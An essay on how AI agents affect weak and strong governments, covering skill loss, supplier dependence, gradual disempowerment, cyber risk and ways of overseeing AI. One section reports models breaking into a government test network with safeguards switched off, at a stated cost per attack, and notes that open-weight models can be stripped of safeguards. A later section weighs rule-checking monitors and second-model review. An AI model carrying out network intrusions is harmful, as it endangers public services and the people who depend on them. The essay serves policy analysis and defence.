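When AI detects a problem, someone still has to act on it. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) cites a field evaluation of software that detected fraudulent firms for a tax department. Inspections confirmed that the firms did not exist, but the department had no clear process for acting on the software's flags, and its follow-up was late and inconsistent. An AI agent could have drafted the notices and tracked the deadlines, but it could not have decided that the department should send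 the notices, or defended that decision to a minister who knew one of the owners.

*AI in government* (Lewis, 2026), written for the Niskanen Center, another think tank, makes the bluntest case for amplification. It argues that institutions that can't define problems, coordinate and hold people accountable "will simply automate their dysfunction more quickly". For example, the US government keeps its retired employees' paper files underground in Pennsylvania. Software that reads scanned files in seconds would barely shorten the wait for a pension, because someone still has to find and carry the paper. Budget rules can also absorb the gains. American agencies often can't keep what they save, so falling cloud computing costs rarely saved taxpayers money.

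Lewis also answers the objection that very capable AI would make such reforms unnecessary because a government could give it everything and name the outcome it wanted. "Everything" is hard to define, since a large government has hundreds of thousands of data sources, systems, legal powers and constraints. Lewis sees the difficulty of joining them as a problem of ownership, security and accountability.

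Part of this argument is weaker now. Lewis wrote in January 2026 that AI's effects would be incremental, but agents have improved very quickly since then. They can also do some of the reform. Lewis recommends data cleaning as an early use of AI, and IGC wants AI to link registries and reconcile records. If agents can build the good records that other tools need, poor records are no longer a fixed obstacle. Lewis's point about permissions still holds however capable the agent is, because a land office that refuses to share its records with the tax office will also refuse the tax office's agent.

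The research organisation Rethink Priorities argues in its 2026 report *What Do Increasing AI Capabilities Mean For Global Health and Development?* that AI tax tools achieve little unless a government is willing to make powerful people pay. Without that will, the tools may only make the government look better run. Rethink Priorities expects AI to help where institutions already work reasonably well and to make many other institutions worse, partly by making surveillance cheaper. It also expects the rulers of fragile states to get richer from demand for the minerals used in AI hardware.

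Supporters of substitution have a good reply from Bihar, where a few reformers at the centre used software to bypass districts that had ignored them. So not every office has to want reform. Agents should reduce the number of skilled people such reformers need, which was one of the main limits on India's payment reforms. But agents don't help a country where nobody at the centre wants the reform, or where officials can get it cancelled, as they did in Bihar.

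A shortage of money also limits what AI can do, and CGD points out that no virtual agent can repair a crumbling clinic. Evidence from older, weaker tools suggests that substitution will grow fastest for work that happens entirely on computers and that the people in charge want done. Amplification should last longest where the work needs physical labor, money or a decision that reduces somebody's power. No trial of agents in a weak public institution has tested this inference.

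### The dangers of successful substitution

An institution that gives its work to AI agents may lose the ability to check them. If a benefits agency with 100 caseworkers hands over its casework, stops hiring, and loses 8 percent of its remaining caseworkers each year, about 43 will be left after ten years, and they will have decided few cases recently. The cheapest way to test the system is to re-decide a random sample of cases, which requires people who can still decide them correctly.

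Skills can start to decline before the AI that would replace them arrives. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that firms and individuals invest less in skills they expect machines to take over. The shortage of those skills then makes the machines more necessary.

It is hard to say how quickly officials would lose their skills. Turkish pupils who practised with an ordinary chatbot did worse in a later exam, but in the Argentine experiment people who had used AI did slightly better afterwards than those who hadn't. Both studies measured people after fairly brief use, and neither followed experienced officials for years. Some skills, such as quick long division in a tax office, aren't worth keeping. A clinic that never had a doctor has little medical skill to lose, although it may stop trying to train anyone once it has AI.

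Dependence on suppliers is easier to document. The Tony Blair Institute reports that companies based in the United States and China make more than 90 percent of frontier models. According to *Who Can Change Course?* (Tran, 2026), a review of research on national control over AI, an agency that leaves a cloud provider may have to rewrite its applications, move large datasets, replace its access controls, rebuild customised models and retrain its staff. A government can have full legal authority over a service and still be unable to change supplier without interrupting it. Rethink Priorities warns that companies could use such dependence to extract favourable policies. A government can reduce the risk by running an open-weight model, which anyone can download, on its own computers, but then it needs engineers and reliable electricity.

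The third danger is that rulers might stop needing their citizens. Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments have served their citizens tolerably well partly because they needed them to pay taxes, staff offices and fight. Voting matters too, but much of the pressure on governments comes from this dependence, even in autocracies. They compare a highly automated state to a rentier state, which lives on oil or similar income. Its rulers hardly need to tax the public, so they can ignore it and buy the loyalty of the elite and the army. If AI produced most of a country's output, and so most of its tax revenue, its government would be in much the same position. Automated police and soldiers would also remove the chance that someone refuses an order.

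This makes bypassing officials look less harmless, because it also removes a point at which they can refuse an order. The health officers in Udaipur who excused absent nurses used their discretion against the people above them. A police officer who refuses to fire on a crowd does the same. Software that removes the first kind of discretion can also remove the second.

Kulveit and colleagues' argument rests on incentives and historical comparison, not on measurements of people losing influence to AI. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI while people gradually lose power. Decay in the institutions that support this progress might well interrupt it. The comparison with oil also has exceptions, such as Norway, which was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Income that doesn't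 depend on citizens may therefore do most of its damage where they had little say to begin with.

### Between weak and overbearing states

Bullock and colleagues describe what a society could lose using an idea from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, who argue that liberty survives only in a "narrow corridor" where the power of the state and the power of society roughly balance. The absent Leviathan, on one side of the corridor, is a state too weak to keep order, protect rights or provide basic services, while the despotic Leviathan, on the other, overpowers society. Both the state and groups in society keep trying to gain power, and new technology shifts the balance between them. Industrialisation, for example, made mass protest easier to organise, and democracies adapted with social insurance and collective bargaining.

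Very capable AI could give the state far better surveillance and enforcement, or it could give private groups abilities that the state can't control. On this view, a rise in state capacity is good only if society's power to resist the state rises with it.

The problem may be worst in weak states. Surveillance happens mostly on computers, needs few local staff and appeals to many rulers, so it meets the conditions under which substitution works best. Rethink Priorities says that AI surveillance tools are already spreading to governments that lack the resources to build them. Clinics and schools meet those conditions much less well. A state could therefore become good at surveillance long before it became good at providing services, and go from too weak to overbearing with little time in the corridor.

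Citizens can use AI too. Lewis describes an assistant that would help people after a disaster by filling in forms for several agencies, tracking the applications and explaining the rules. A similar assistant could write appeals or search published contracts for signs of fraud. This would strengthen society relative to the state, provided that courts and newspapers were free to use what the assistant found. The remedies that Bullock and colleagues propose, such as human oversight and technology that protects privacy, mostly depend on a government willing to accept limits, so they are more useful for keeping a country inside the corridor than for moving one into it.

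### Attacks with other people's AI

A government that decides not to use AI can still be attacked with it. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, measures this risk by letting models attack simulated company networks. In April 2026 a model got through AISI's small, weakly defended test network for the first time. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports results on a much harder network with stronger security controls and no deliberate way in.

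Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that AISI spent five months building the test network with a security company, and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts, and GPT-6 Astra on all 11 that finished. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never broke in. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

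The test conditions favoured the attacker. AISI had switched off the safeguards that stop the public versions from helping with attacks. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave the model a head start. A well-staffed organisation would be harder to break into, but many government offices have nobody watching their networks, and few have controls as good as the test network's. At $168 each, attacks on 1,000 such networks would cost $168,000.

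Criminals can't simply buy these models with the safeguards off, but they can download open-weight models and remove any safeguards themselves. Attackers can therefore use the same models that free a ministry from dependence on its supplier. AISI found that open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind the leading ones in its cyber tests in 2025. The gap had narrowed by early 2026, although AISI warned that open-weight models might not match the leading models' latest jumps.

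Real attacks seem to be following. In November, the NCSC said it had seen a marked rise since September in attacks that used AI (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers were using cheap open models and familiar weaknesses. The NCSC's head, Richard Horne, had given a similar warning earlier that month (Martin, 2026, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Attackers can now find and exploit, on a huge scale, flaws that organisations have tolerated for years.

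Software companies are also using AI to fix flaws faster, sometimes hundreds in a single update. An update protects only the offices that install it, and it can show attackers what to look for in the others. Defenders also have less freedom to use AI than attackers do, as an NCSC official argued in September. An attacker loses little if its agent crashes a hospital's computers, while a defender whose agent does the same has shut the hospital. All this looks like amplification, since well-run offices may end up safer than before and neglected ones much less safe, including in countries that never adopted AI.

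### What safe absorption requires

The cases so far suggest five abilities that a society needs. Outsiders can supply some of them more easily than others.

| Requirement | What it takes | Can outsiders supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| Detect failure | Staff who can decide a sample of cases correctly, and records of what happened next | Partly. They can test the model, but not easily how local offices use it |
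| Stop a system | Legal power, and somebody willing to use it | Hardly at all |
| Work without it | A simpler fallback, and data in a form that other software can read | Partly |
| Contest its decisions | Notice of the decision and its reasons, and a body that can reverse it | Partly, for example through legal aid |
| Withstand others' AI | Updated software, backups, and people to respond to an attack | Largely |

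Robodebt showed that the ability to detect a failure doesn't guarantee the ability to stop it. Tran calls what was missing "authoritative corrigibility", meaning that evidence of a fault can reach a body with the power to demand a response and a correction. Tran pairs it with "retained option value", meaning that the institution still has a practical alternative to the system. A regulator that discovers a serious fault in a pension system won't switch it off if nobody can pay pensions without it.

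The fallback can be crude. If its payment agent failed, a welfare office could pay everyone last month's amount and correct the differences later. Some payments would be wrong, but few families would go hungry. An office with only 20 of its former 100 caseworkers could send those payments in a day, while deciding every claim by hand would take five times as long as it did with the full staff. Andhra Pradesh's paper list for people whose fingerprints the scanner rejected was a similar fallback.

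AI assistants could help claimants write better appeals, but if many more people appealed, the queue at the tribunals would grow. A safer rule for a state with few judges is to require a person to confirm any automated decision that takes money away before it takes effect. The number of harmful decisions then can't grow faster than the number of people checking them.

Rich countries don't automatically meet these requirements. Australia had all the abilities in the table and still ran Robodebt for four years. A capable autocracy can detect faults and defend its networks, but its citizens can contest few of its decisions. A poor democracy with active courts may be quicker to stop a harmful system once somebody exposes it, as Kenya was with Worldcoin. Tran found that indicators from the OECD, the IMF and the World Bank leave correction and exit largely unmeasured, so they can't be used to identify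 the countries that meet the requirements.

### Options for states with little capacity

Countries could share the work of overseeing AI. Ten countries that can each afford three specialists could together employ a team of thirty. Many of them will be using the same few models, so one team could test a model for all of them, negotiate with its supplier and pass on reports of incidents like the Medicare breach. Aviation already works roughly this way, with most countries accepting the big regulators' approval of an aircraft design but inspecting their own airlines. However, a mistake by the shared team could affect every country that relies on it, as happened when American regulators approved Boeing's 737 MAX. China grounded the plane two days before the United States did, which suggests that countries can share testing and still keep the power to suspend a model themselves.

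A shared team may not know that a chatbot confuses two Tamil words, or that a clinic's staff ignore red warnings. Its members also have to trust each other with their data and agree on who pays. Governments have started with easier forms of cooperation, such as the regional dialogue on AI policy that the IDB held in Costa Rica in 2025. The Tony Blair Institute recommends regional computing centres.

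**Using AI to oversee AI.** People can't read everything that thousands of agents do. IDB describes research on software outside the agent that checks each action against a set of rules as it happens, and blocks or escalates the dangerous ones. In experiments it blocked high-risk actions without spoiling the agents' work. This suits a weak state, as payment systems did, because a small central team can write the rules for everyone. But such software can't check whether the rules are just. It would have allowed Robodebt, because the fault there lay in the government's own instructions.

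A second model can check an agent's decisions for mistakes that break no rule. If the agent gets 5 percent of cases wrong and the second model catches 80 percent of those errors, 1 percent of cases stay wrong. But if the two models share a blind spot that accounts for half of the errors, the second model misses all of those, and 3 percent of cases stay wrong even if it catches 80 percent of the rest. The office would see the same reassuring reports either way, but it can detect a shared blind spot by mixing in cases that its own staff have already decided.

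**Adopting more slowly.** Lewis advises starting with low-risk work, such as cleaning data, summarising documents and tracking applications, so that an agency learns to supervise AI before much depends on it. Waiting also has drawbacks. The Tony Blair Institute cites nine million deaths a year from treatable conditions because care is poor or out of reach. IDB warns that countries that delay will have no say in the standards agents use. Delay doesn't protect a country from attacks, and may leave it without the AI tools that help find its weak points.

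The order in which a state adopts AI applications may matter more than the speed. In the Philippines' tuberculosis screening programme, software reads chest X-rays and a laboratory test follows, which soon reveals many of the software's errors. But officials may never discover that software has wrongly refused a pension, because the pensioner may not know whom to ask. A state with few people to check decisions could use the X-ray software now and leave refusals to its staff.

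A government can also adopt agents quickly and cut staff slowly. If caseworkers kept deciding a random tenth of cases, they would keep their skills, and the agency could continually compare their decisions with the agent's. It would also have people who could train others if the agent had to be switched off. This would use about a tenth of the staff time the agents could save, and a finance ministry looking for savings may well refuse to fund it.
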